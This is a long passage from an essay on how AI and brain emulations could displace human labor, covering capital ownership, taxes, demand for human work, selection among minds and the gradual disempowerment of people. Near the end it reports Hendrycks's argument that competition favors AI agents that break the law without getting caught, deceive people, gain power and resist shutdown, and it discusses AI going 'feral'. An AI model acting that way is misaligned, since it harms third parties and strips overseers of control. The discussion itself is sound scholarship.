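The number of horses later recovered because people liked riding and keeping them. *The demographics of the U.S. equine population* (Kilby, 2007) puts it at about ten million, and EquiManagement's *Business Briefs* reports 6.7 million from a 2023 survey.

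Tabarrok thinks people would do better against AI than horses did against engines, for three reasons. Engines beat horses by a similar margin at everything horses did, but AI's advantage over people varies between tasks, so people can specialize where it is smallest. People, unlike horses, can also use new technology. And people own the AI, so they can spend the extra income on services from other people, whereas tractor owners spent theirs mostly on things horses could not provide.

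The first two differences matter most while AI still has weaknesses, because neither specializing nor operating machines guarantees workers a living wage once machines work cheaply and well on their own. Tabarrok's worst case is fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence, which would replace many workers without making the economy much richer. Tabarrok also worries that people might spend most of their income on AI-made status goods in virtual worlds.

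The biggest difference between horses and human workers is ownership. Horses owned nothing and could not vote, so when their work lost its value, their owners bred fewer of them. Humanity as a whole would own the machines that replaced its workers, but that would not help people with no property, who would have to rely mainly on their right to vote for a share.

### Living on returns

Hanson expects most people to do well without wages. He told Klein that all humans would have to retire soon after emulations arrived, but that collectively they would be rich and "get richer fast". In 1994 he argued that total wealth would rise even as wages fell, so someone who owned a mixture of land, buildings and company shares could stop working and still get richer.

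Suppose a couple has $400,000 in shares when both lose their jobs, and they need $40,000 a year. At a 5% return they receive only $20,000, so their savings run out in about 14 years. If rapid growth raises the return to 20%, they receive $80,000. If they spend half their returns each year, their wealth doubles about every seven years. But if the whole economy's wealth grows 20% a year, their share of it halves every eight years.

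Their neighbors earned just as much but saved nothing. After wages fall to $6,300, they cannot cover their rent, let alone buy shares. If they had invested $50,000 beforehand, a 20% return would give them $10,000 a year, more than the new wage. Hanson advised people to build varied investments in advance, perhaps by exchanging part of their future wages for shares in a fund. He told Klein that the change could take as little as five years once it began, so everyone should have assets or insurance before it begins.

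Many people have little to invest. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. In 2023 the richest 1% of households owned 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half owned 1%.

Owning a home might not be enough to support someone without wages. Trammell and Patel note that the median American house costs about as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of its value comes from the building and from being near other people, so a rise in the price of land for solar panels or robot factories would add little to the home's value. A retired owner would still have somewhere to live but would need another source of income.

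### Whether inequality would keep growing

Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth concentrates because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because a shortage of workers limited this concentration. As the rich bought more machines, the return on each machine fell, just as a third hammer adds little for a person with two hands. Meanwhile, the workers who used the machines earned more. Once machines can do all the work, owners can keep adding them without returns falling much.

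Differences in saving would then build up over generations. Suppose two families each have $1 million and earn 20% a year, but one spends 5% of its wealth each year and the other spends 15%. After 50 years both are richer, but the first is more than 90 times as rich as the second. Ordinary savers could also miss the best investments, because they usually cannot buy into private companies, whose share of US corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global tax on capital, with higher rates for the rich, would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

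In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that labor's share of income would fall to zero. Albrecht argues that this requires either machines that are perfect substitutes for people or capital that grows forever. Capital stops growing if returns fall too low. If a $100 machine loses $30 of its value each year to wear and newer models, and investors want a $3 annual return, they will stop adding machines once an extra one earns less than $33 a year. A shortage of land could push returns below that level. Capital might then receive 70% or 80% of income, with the rest going to workers.

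That is a good objection to the prediction that labor's share of income will reach zero, but inequality could become extreme even if it doesn't. If capital received 80% of income and the poorest half of households still owned 1% of capital, their investments would bring them less than 1% of all income. The remaining 20% would be wages, which they would share with everyone else who worked.

Albrecht also argues that a capital tax would hurt workers. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax, a 50% tax means machines have to earn 10% before tax. Companies stop buying machines that would earn less, and the people who would have worked with those machines produce less and earn lower wages. A global tax would stop investors from moving their money abroad, but they could still save less.

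This problem is serious as long as people and machines make each other more productive, but it becomes less serious as machines take over all the work. In the simplest version of Restrepo's model, a person's eventual pay does not depend on the number of computers, so a tax that slowed the building of computers would not lower that pay. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth even more than it does today, but they think limiting inequality justifies the slower growth.

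### Ways to share the returns

Restrepo suggests a universal income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. In the example with a thousandfold increase in workers, paying each of the million people $50,000 a year would cost $50 billion, about 0.6% of output or less than 2% of the rent on land. Real economies would have to become far more productive for the payment to be this cheap, but if they did, the main obstacle would be political.

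The money could come from several taxes:

- **Land and natural resources.** Landowners cannot move their land abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. Trammell and Patel object that the tax can't raise more than resources earn, currently about 5% of income. But if scarce land were the reason wages had collapsed, rents would be much higher, and so would the possible revenue.
- **Consumption.** Albrecht mentions Basil Halperin's point that governments could tax spending instead of capital. Trammell and Patel added in January 2026 that a flat tax on spending, paid back equally to everyone, need not discourage saving. It would not stop ownership from becoming concentrated, however.
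- **Copies.** Hanson's alternative to banning uploads was to tax them and their copies. Since competition would leave copies with almost no spare income, they would have to charge more, and employers would want fewer of them. Hanson also noted that the tax would take money from poor copies and give it to relatively rich humans, and warned against making it especially heavy.
- **Inheritances.** Trammell and Patel favor taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones, perhaps with a payment to every baby. They expect this to discourage saving less than other capital taxes, because people care less about money for their heirs than about money they will spend themselves.

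Governments could also own capital and share the income with the public. Restrepo proposes treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. If a government owned a tenth of a computing industry that made $5 trillion a year, it could pay 500 million people $1,000 each per year. Trammell and Patel consider a state that owns all capital, with AI entrepreneurs competing to run its businesses and people receiving cash. Under either plan, people's incomes would depend on whoever controlled the government.

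Policy could broaden private ownership too. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for companies to sell shares to the public and letting some banks invest small savers' deposits more freely. They also raise the possibility of limiting how fast people can spend their assets. In an economy without wages, a family that spent everything would have almost no way to recover, and its children would inherit nothing.

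Countries acting alone would have trouble taxing investors who can move. Suppose two countries start with equal amounts of capital, machines earn 5% a year, and investors put all their returns into the country with lower taxes. That country has twice as much capital as the other after about eight years. At a 100% return, this takes less than a year. Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to coordinate their taxes, but they expect this to become harder because a tax haven that attracted enough capital could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

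Poor countries would have the most to lose. They have been catching up with rich ones by combining imported machinery with cheap labor. Trammell and Patel, citing the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, write that this would stop working once machines could replace labor. Natural resources would provide some income, but foreigners own many of them, including about half of South Africa's. An American universal income would not help a garment worker in Bangladesh who lost their job to an American company's robots.

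## Work reserved for people by preference or law

People with no land or shares could still earn a living if customers wanted a human worker or the law required one. Customer demand is the strongest reason to expect paid human work to last, because a machine that outperformed people at every task would still not be a person. Legal protection is easier to remove, especially when people can buy the same service somewhere with looser rules.

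### What customers want from a person

A good enough machine could help a therapy patient who only wants to stop having panic attacks, but another patient may want a relationship with someone who cares about them. The Stanford Center on Longevity quotes the researcher Allison Pugh, who says a machine can copy a worker's skill but not "the relationship between two human beings". An art collector may want a painting because it is rare and a particular artist made it. A company may hire a lawyer partly so that someone is responsible if the advice is wrong.

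Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people keep only because they are human, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. They argue that these jobs will last only if customers can tell people from machines, still prefer people when the machine is at least as good, and can afford to pay them. A robot priest might make small mistakes on purpose to pass as human. If artificial judges became more accurate and humane than human ones, insisting on a human judge might come to seem brutish.

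### What people pay for human work

*Struggle Premium* (2026) reports that 72.9% of survey respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a person than for similar work by AI.

People's preference for human work does not always change what they will pay. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson showed 654 participants part of a short story and told them that either a person or an AI had written it. Participants who thought an AI had written it rated it lower, but were willing to give up as much money and effort to finish it as those who thought a person had. Afterward, according to Stuff, almost 40% of participants said they would have paid less for an AI story.

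In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market for computer games with 1,025 Americans. Some participants designed games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent, and an AI designed other games on its own. Consumers said how much they would pay to play a new game for at least a minute instead of the basic version. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for amateurs' games. Games by professionals in creative industries also earned less than the AI's.

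Telling consumers who had designed each game made no measurable difference. Without labels, the AI's games were worth 6.8 cents more than the human ones, and with labels they were worth 6.0 cents more. Consumers remembered the labels correctly for 92.8% of games, so they had noticed them.

This is good evidence against a general willingness to pay for a human designer. But playing a game for a minute gives people little chance to form a relationship or gain status, and AI wrote the code for the "human" games too. Conlon and Schwardmann think their results apply to ordinary creative jobs, but are less sure about markets with star performers, such as music and books.

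Rarity may matter more for physical art. *What will be scarce?*, an essay by the economist Alex Imas, describes an experiment in which people bid on art prints. Bidders valued a human-made print 44% more if it was the only copy than if it was one of many, and an AI-made print 21% more. In a 2026 interview with Patel, however, Imas said the number of copies made no difference for AI prints. In both accounts, being unique added more value to the human work. The essay does not report how many people took part.

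The evidence that people prefer humans is strongest for emotional support. In the nine studies in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, 6,282 participants received AI-written replies about emotional situations in their lives. Participants who were told that a person had written the replies found them more empathic and supportive, but valued them less if they suspected that the person had used AI. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* reports that some would wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get one from a chatbot immediately.

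Restrepo expects that enough compute would overcome even this preference. He asks whether anyone would still insist on a human therapist if an AI were as good as the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly, never got tired and was always available. In his model, the value of human contact only raises the amount of compute needed to replace the therapist.

Restrepo is probably right about patients who mainly want their panic attacks to stop. He is less convincing about people who want someone to care about them, because people rate a text lower if they think AI wrote it, according to the review *AI-Generated Empathy*. The review also found that people rate AI's writing as more empathic than human writing, so better wording may still win some of these people over.

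### Large price gaps and familiarity

These experiments do not show whether people would keep paying for a human if AI cost almost nothing. Suppose a patient would pay up to $60 an hour more for a human therapist than for an AI. If the AI costs $50 an hour, the therapist can charge up to $110. If the AI's price falls to $1, the therapist can charge only $61. If the AI then improves so much that the patient would pay just $20 extra for a human, the therapist can charge only $21, which may not be enough to live on.

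Familiarity with AI could weaken or strengthen the preference for human work. Imas told Patel that many people expect patients to accept AI therapists once they get used to them. But people still spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch chess engines, which play better. A researcher who ran three experiments on AI art, each with 100 participants, writes in Scientific American that moral resistance to it is something people "learn over time".

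Buyers also have to know who did the work. In research described by Columbia Business School, people generally could not tell human-made images from AI-generated ones, even when they felt sure they could. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that buyers will pay more for goods with proof of human origin. In-person services are easier to verify, at least until robots can pass for people.

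### Why a fixed share of spending would protect labor's share

If people always spent 10% of their income on work that only humans could do, labor's share of income could not fall below about 10%. The overall labor share is an average across types of spending:

labor share = sum of (share of income spent on each type of product × fraction of that spending paid as wages)

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) uses the same kind of average for public and private services. If 10% of income goes to services performed by people, all of it is paid as wages, and machines do everything else, the labor share is 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0, or 10%. If 40% of the spending on those services goes to rent and equipment instead, the labor share is 6%.

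Better machines cannot lower this figure, and they make the human workers richer. Suppose world income is $100 trillion and a billion workers share 10% of it, so each earns $10,000 a year. If machines raise world income tenfold, each earns $100,000. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, wages level off and labor's share of income falls to zero.

The two results differ because Restrepo assumes that some finite amount of compute can replace a person in every kind of work. No amount of compute can do so if the customer is paying for a person. For labor's share of income to stay above zero, spending on people must also keep pace with income. If it stayed at $10 trillion while world income grew without limit, labor's share would still fall to zero, as it does with supplementary work in Restrepo's model.

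Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gets a similar result for physical tasks. If machines can never do one essential physical task, and people spend a constant share of income on it, labor's share of income settles at that level. If machines can do the task but need an enormous amount of compute, labor keeps its share temporarily. In Bara's example, labor's share stays at about half for 80 years, then falls to zero once there is enough compute.

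The 10% has to come from everyone's income, including machine owners' income. If barbers and teachers spend a tenth of their wages on each other's services and the rest on machine-made goods, most of their money goes to the owners. That money returns to barbers and teachers only if the owners hire them too. If owners reinvest most of their income in more machines, spending on people could be far below 10% of total income.

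Most of the 10% might also go to very few people, such as famous performers. Or so many people could compete for a small number of human-only jobs that pay would fall below subsistence, as Korinek and Juelfs warn.

### Whether people would spend more on each other as they got richer

Imas expects growing demand for what he calls the relational sector, where a person's involvement is part of what the customer is buying. It includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as the arts. As farming became more productive, its share of American workers fell from about 40% in 1900 to less than 2% today, and people spent more of their income on other things. Imas thinks cheap AI-made goods will similarly shift spending toward the relational sector.

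Rich households already spend more on this kind of work. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. Imas notes that Starbucks reversed some of its automation and hired more baristas per store after deciding that customers valued hospitality. Imas predicts that labor's share will remain substantial, but not that it will rise.

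In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that even a mild preference for human services could have a large effect:

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−machine goods)) + (1 − e^(−human services))

Machine goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1, but people tire of machine goods as they get more of them. If there is always one unit of human services, people spend 9% of their budget on human services when there is one unit of machine goods, 52% when there are five, and 99% when there are ten.

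Trammell nevertheless expects labor's share to approach zero, mainly because inventors keep creating new things to buy. The share of income spent on singers, for example, is still close to zero. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their money on singers, but people invented cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today as competitors introduced new sodas. AI could invent new products much faster than people do.

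Human services also take up the customer's time. If machine-made entertainment became far better than any concert, some people would not give up an evening of it to attend a concert, even if the tickets were free. Trammell expects many passengers to feel this way about human taxi drivers.

Trammell's argument about new products seriously weakens any prediction that people will always spend 10% of their income on human work. Rich people today can buy only what already exists, so their spending is a poor guide to an economy full of new inventions. Imas has a stronger case for the next few decades, because the relational sector already employs nearly 50 million Americans. But most of them work in fields such as nursing and teaching, where customers want results as well as human contact. Arts, entertainment and recreation, where the performer often matters most, make up only 1.1% of US GDP, and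 wages in that sector less than 0.6%.

### Whether altered people would count

Most customers would probably accept service from a person with selected genes or a brain implant. Patients, for example, rarely ask whether their nurse has taken a stimulant. Contests are an exception, because a chess player with a computer implant would be cheating. Korinek and Juelfs add that enhancement might be too expensive for most workers.

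Demand for emulations' work is harder to predict. A patient who believed that an emulated therapist was conscious might value its sympathy as much as a living person's. Others would see it as a machine, or want someone physically present. Collectors might pay little for a painting by one of a thousand copies of an artist. *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty* (2026) suggests that tailoring AI to a person earns that person more credit for its images but does not overcome people's resistance to AI art. An emulation would resemble the artist far more closely than a tailored AI does, so this is only weak evidence about how people would value an emulation's art.

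If customers did accept emulations, a stable labor share would not protect unaltered people. Suppose a billion unaltered people receive 10% of all income for human services, and nine billion equally popular emulations start offering the same services. The labor share stays at 10%, because emulations earn wages too, but the unaltered people's share of income falls to 1%.

### Licenses, liability and required approval

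The law can also reserve work for people. A licensing law may allow only a qualified person to practice medicine, and a court may need a human judge to decide a sentence. Liability rules make someone pay for mistakes. Imas told Patel that such rules keep lawyers employed for reasons unrelated to their ability.

Liability is weak protection for human jobs because a company can insure itself against an AI's mistakes. If an AI reviews contracts for $1 each and one review in 10,000 leads to a $100,000 loss, insurance would cost about $10 per contract plus the insurer's expenses. The service would still be far cheaper than a lawyer who charges $200.

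Requiring a person's approval can save the profession but not most of its jobs. If a doctor takes 20 minutes to treat a patient but one minute to approve an AI's prescription, one doctor can do the work of 20.

Utah is relaxing in stages the requirement that a physician approve an AI's prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

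If each check takes three minutes, the first 100 patients require five hours of a physician's time. A weekly sample of 20 prescriptions would take one hour, whether the AI treated 100 patients that week or 10,000. Acne creams are fairly low-risk, so regulators could learn little about surgery from success in Utah. But as evidence of safety accumulated, they could use the same stages for other treatments.

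### Bans and competition between governments

Licensing protects one occupation at a time. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would instead try to keep human workers' strongest competitors from being built. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it. The magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalize today's AI. If the bill left current models legal, people would still have to compete with them.

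Bans also deprive customers of cheaper or better products. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Goldberg and Lam found that AI-made creative work substitutes for human work, but still concluded that the benefits to consumers and the market were a reason not to ban it.

Foreign competition makes it harder to keep laws that reserve work for people. Suppose one country requires human accountants, who charge $200 an hour, while its neighbor allows AI that does the same work for $5. Companies in the first country will have higher costs, and some will move or secretly send their accounts abroad. Trammell told Patel that he expects rules reserving lawmaking, judging and licensed professions for people to be "transitional", because much more efficient AI-run political systems would tend to outcompete the others.

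Some restrictions last for decades. New Jersey has banned self-service gasoline since 1949, although drivers in neighboring states fill their own tanks. The rule costs each driver little, inspectors can easily see who is pumping, and drivers who want to avoid it have to leave the state. Even so, Oregon ended a similar ban in 2023. Governments have more control over courts, because a verdict from an AI court abroad has no force in their country unless they recognize it. They could keep human judges for as long as voters were willing to pay for them.

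Most office work has none of these protections. Companies can send it abroad in seconds, inspectors would struggle to tell whether a person or an AI did it, and the savings from using AI could be very large. Unless the major economies adopted similar rules, legal limits would probably protect judges and gas station attendants for longer than accountants and programmers.

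## Whether competition would also change what minds value and who holds power

Laws that reserve work for people last only as long as those in power want to keep them. Over a long period, competition could favor minds that care about little except growing. It could also give governments less reason to listen to ordinary people, whose work they would no longer need.

### How small differences in growth add up

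*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants multiply faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. Emulations would meet them because people differ in their values, a copy starts with its original's values, and some values lead to more copies than others.

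Suppose one type of mind reinvests everything it earns and grows 10% per period, while another spends some of its income on leisure and grows 9%. The first type starts with 1% of the total, so it is a 99th of the size of the second. To reach 99% of the total it must become 99 times as large as the second, which takes:

periods = ln(99 × 99) ÷ ln(1.10 ÷ 1.09) ≈ 1,006

The table shows how the answer depends on the gap in growth and the length of a period.

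| Growth of the slower type | Periods needed | If a period is a year | If a period is a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 10,100 | 10,100 years | 840 years |
| 9% | 1,006 | About 1,000 years | 84 years |
| 5% | 198 | About 200 years | 16 years |

If selection took a thousand years, laws, religions and technology would probably change many times before it finished. That is much less likely if it takes 84 years, which is why Hanson argued in 1994 that fast copying would make selection on values important again. Human evolution is too slow to keep up with a changing world. The Hutterites, a North American religious group, are still a tiny minority after averaging nine children per family for a century. An upload, however, could make a copy as soon as someone paid for the hardware, and the copy would inherit its values far more reliably than a child does. Lenders would speed this up by looking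 for the people whose values made them most likely to repay.

Hanson expected selection to favor minds that earned the highest long-term return on everything they spent, including spending on rest. Minds that copied themselves as often as possible would soon run out of money. Selection would also favor a relaxed attitude to death. Suppose a copy costs $1,000 and has a 10% chance of earning $20,000, but otherwise runs out of money and loses its hardware. A hundred such copies cost $100,000 and bring in about $200,000, but a mind that regards each failure as a death will turn down this chance to double its money.

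### Bostrom's two scenarios

In a 2004 chapter, Bostrom asked what would happen to minds that spend part of their income on what makes life worthwhile if they had to compete with minds that spend only on competing. He described two bad outcomes but did not predict either.

In the first scenario, uploads gradually outsource their thinking to separate modules. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient and lose out over time. Eventually, the economy may consist of modules that work together very efficiently but have no conscious experience. Bostrom doesn't object to conscious machines replacing biological people, but he would consider a rich and technologically advanced society without any conscious beings a disaster.

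This scenario assumes that splitting minds into separate modules would make them more efficient. But a language module might have to fit a mathematics module so closely that the most efficient arrangement would still be a mind about as complex as a person's. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no compelling reason to count on it. The scenario also assumes that the most efficient arrangement would be unconscious, and philosophers disagree about how anyone could tell whether it was.

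In the second scenario, minds stay conscious but do nothing except dull work. Humor, love, games and music presumably helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but they might not help an upload to earn money. Some of these activities may have evolved to show off qualities that are hard to see, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom doubts that future minds would still need such displays, because minds that reproduce by copying have no mates to attract and an auditor could inspect a mind's qualities directly.

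Error-checking could prevent random changes during copying, but that would not be enough to stop such minds from appearing. Minds also change as they learn, and some people alive today would probably give up leisure and make many copies of themselves if they could.

A government could instead tax the minds that only compete and subsidize the others. Suppose each group owns half of a country's wealth, and the first group's wealth grows 10% a year while the second's grows 9%. If the government transfers about 0.45% of the first group's wealth to the second each year, both grow 9.5% and their shares stay equal. But if an equally rich neighbor contains only minds whose wealth grows 10%, the first country will have 1% of the two countries' combined wealth after about 1,000 years, or after 84 years if these are monthly growth rates. Selection would then act on countries instead of individuals.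 This is why Bostrom thinks only a singleton, which has no outside competitors, could control selection permanently.

### Whether people would lose what they value

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had a similar worry about *The Age of Em*. He expected employers to drug and edit emulations until they thought only about the task in front of them. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that such workers would not be very productive. Breaks improve people's work even when they are well motivated, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and friendship and love help people work together. Alexander, who has a demanding full-time job and writes long essays, is the kind of person an emulation economy would want to copy. Hanson thinks that if we admire workaholics today, we should be able to see value in the lives of emulations like them.

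This is a good answer for the first emulations, because editing a brain without damaging it would be hard. It is weaker for later ones, and Hanson offers no long-term assurances. A commenter on the same post pointed out that an edit that saved 10% of an emulation's processing power could let its copies take over a whole industry.

Minds that plan ahead could also protect what they value. A mind that loves music could put off all its concerts and grow 10% per period. After 500 periods it would be about 96 times as rich as if it had grown 9%, and could afford many more concerts. Selection would not work against it while it waited, because it would behave exactly like a mind that cared only about growth.

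The danger is that the mind would no longer care about music by then. If 1% of the minds that still had their original values lost them in each period, fewer than 1% would have them after 500 periods. If the rate were 0.1%, about 61% would. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts", in which a mind gives someone it trusts the power to reverse any change to itself that it would not have approved of beforehand. An upload could give this power to an earlier copy of itself. Such pacts might work against sudden changes, but a long series of small ones would be harder to catch. Postponing enjoyment also makes sense only if the competition eventually eases.

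Slow selection would at least leave time to react. If one type grew 10% a month and another grew 9%, the faster type would take about 22 years to go from 1% of the total to 10%. A government that could measure the change would not have to prevent every case at the start. But if the slower type grew only 5% a month, the same change would take just over four years.

### Groups of copies that sacrifice their members

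Selection might also favor groups whose members accept deletion when it helps the group. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that copies of one person could form such "superorganisms". In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere. Someone who believes this might not mind being deleted as long as other copies carried on.

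Such a group could restart from rested copies. It could also try out training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best copies and delete the rest. If ordinary emulations earn $5.10 an hour and members of the group do 10% more work per hour, the group can pay up to $5.61 for an hour of hardware and outbid everyone else for the computers that emulations run on.

The group might also be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagines a country that could destroy its enemy with a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population when the enemy struck back. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism could replace its lost members on newly built hardware, so it might consider the attack worthwhile.

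In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that shared values are hard to maintain, and that both animals and human organizations maintain them much better in small groups than in large ones. Copies that learn different jobs also become less alike, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that kept restarting from a single version would therefore lose much of its ability to innovate. Hanson thinks ordinary contracts could provide most of the same benefits. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that the copy's life would end when the copy could no longer pay for hardware.

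Hanson's reply makes it doubtful that a superorganism would grow large enough to run the world. It does less to rule out minds that accept deletion easily, because a mind would also need that attitude to sign such a contract. Hanson accepts that there would be some selection for it, though much less than would be needed to produce devotion to a superorganism.

### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied the argument to AI. In his example, one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, while a rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents take an illegal shortcut that earns $1 million but carries a 10% chance of a $5 million fine, for an average gain of $500,000. Other companies see the higher profits and copy the rival's agents. Hendrycks expects this kind of competition to spread agents that deceive people,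 gain power and resist being switched off, even if nobody sets out to build them. The change could be very fast, since a new generation of AI might take minutes instead of decades.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich object that Lewontin's conditions can be met no matter who or what does the selecting. Dogs meet them, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by controlling which ones had puppies. AI developers similarly decide which models to train, release and retire. They also redesign models from scratch and borrow features from competitors, whereas natural selection usually works gradually, on small inherited changes. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI would be very dangerous if it went "feral", copying itself and competing for resources without human control.

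The comparison with dogs shows that competition alone does not produce selfish AI. But a breeder can easily see whether a dog bites, while a developer may not be able to tell whether a model would deceive its users. People also sometimes want an aggressive dog or AI, and Boudry and Friederich mention fighting dogs and military AI as examples. The agents that take illegal shortcuts are a similar case, because they satisfy their owner while harming someone else.

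*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, draws much the same distinction, between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control how AI reproduces, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without that control. HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, reports that the three researchers want human control over AI reproduction to be central and "absolute and complete". In Quillette, Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) replies that ecosystem scenarios are further off than the three suggest.

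Human control could also weaken without any AI escaping it. Claude already leads some of Anthropic's AI research, under human supervision. If its share of that research keeps rising, AI will increasingly develop new AI systems, and people will have to judge results they did little to produce.

### The pressure to alter oneself

Competition can change minds without replacing them, if individuals alter themselves to keep up. Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* compares this to a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a virus's RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to infect anything, so shorter strands that copied faster took over. After 74 generations it had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220. Sotala fears that people could lose humor, friendship or individuality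 once technology made these unnecessary for success.

A person who gave up 1% of their remaining values at each of 200 steps would keep only about 13% of what they originally cared about, even though each step might seem reasonable. Someone who lets software plan their week, for example, gives up very little.

Whether someone can afford to refuse an edit depends mainly on whether they live on wages or on property. Suppose an emulation earns $5.10 an hour and pays $5 an hour for hardware. If its competitors accept an edit that lets them do 10% more work, the price of work falls, and an hour of the unedited emulation's work is worth only $4.64. It must then accept the edit, find another income or stop running. An emulation with $1 million invested at 5% receives $50,000 a year, which covers the roughly $43,800 a year it pays for hardware without working. It can refuse the edit for as long as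 the law protects its property and hardware stays affordable. If competition raised the price of hardware by 20%, its investment income would no longer cover the expense.

Unaltered people face little such pressure now, because nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy adult better at a job. The pressure would be greatest if alterations worked well and AI still could not do the job. Even then, people with enough property could stay unaltered, like Hanson's "rich but marginalized" families, but they might have less and less say in how the world was run.

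### Governments that no longer need people

An unaltered person's savings and rights are only as secure as the institutions that protect them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human labor. People also influence these institutions deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. If AI replaced human labor, people could lose power even if no AI rebelled and nobody planned it.

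This could happen through taxes. Suppose a government raises $80 billion a year from workers and $20 billion from companies. If a tenth of the workers stop paying in protest, it loses 8% of its revenue. After automation, it raises $20 billion from people and $480 billion from AI companies, so it loses only 0.4% if a tenth of the people stop paying. The government also has less reason to pay for schools, because its revenue no longer depends on educated workers.

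Rulers need people to serve in their armies and police forces. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, especially if they have relatives in it. Automated weapons would remove that worry, and AI surveillance might stop the crowd from gathering. If AI also drafted and interpreted most laws, the laws might become so complicated that citizens could not challenge them without using AI.

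Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources and can ignore their citizens more easily than governments that depend on taxes. *Position* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should start taxing AI now, before they lose the incentive to look after people. Its claim that most people in such states, including Saudi Arabia, live in abject poverty is overstated. Saudi citizens are fairly well off, but they cannot vote out their government. That fits what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but no longer have much influence, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot get even what they need to live.

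Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments may fail to keep the economy serving people, and voters may fail to keep governments in line, because fixing one institution can put more strain on another. For example, a universal income would replace lost wages, but it would also make people depend on the state just when the state no longer needed them. Companies that profited from AI could spend part of the money on lobbying and changing public opinion. Owning capital might not protect people either, since England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution very rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

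### Objections about votes and resistance

One objection to the claim that humans would lose power is that they would still have the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes legal entities called "A-corps" for AI agents, says that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, so the remedies for a loss of political power are political. The treatment of pensioners supports this view. Most of them no longer work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway has also stayed democratic despite its large oil income.

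These examples show that a government can keep serving people whose work it does not need. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still relies on human soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Pensioners have working children who expect to retire too. No country has yet tried to keep elections meaningful when almost nobody's labor mattered, so the examples are only moderately reassuring.

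Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that Kulveit and colleagues, who describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another, leave out the feedback that would slow this process down. People notice what is happening to them and form movements, and how they interpret AI may matter as much as what it does. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, the expectation of very powerful AI could set off a major social conflict before the AI exists.

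Jedlička is right that a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mostly as something that competition and AI-run security forces would weaken. Resistance therefore has the best chance early, while strikes still cost money and soldiers can still refuse orders. But conflict might not leave people better off, because it could frighten a government into automating its police sooner.

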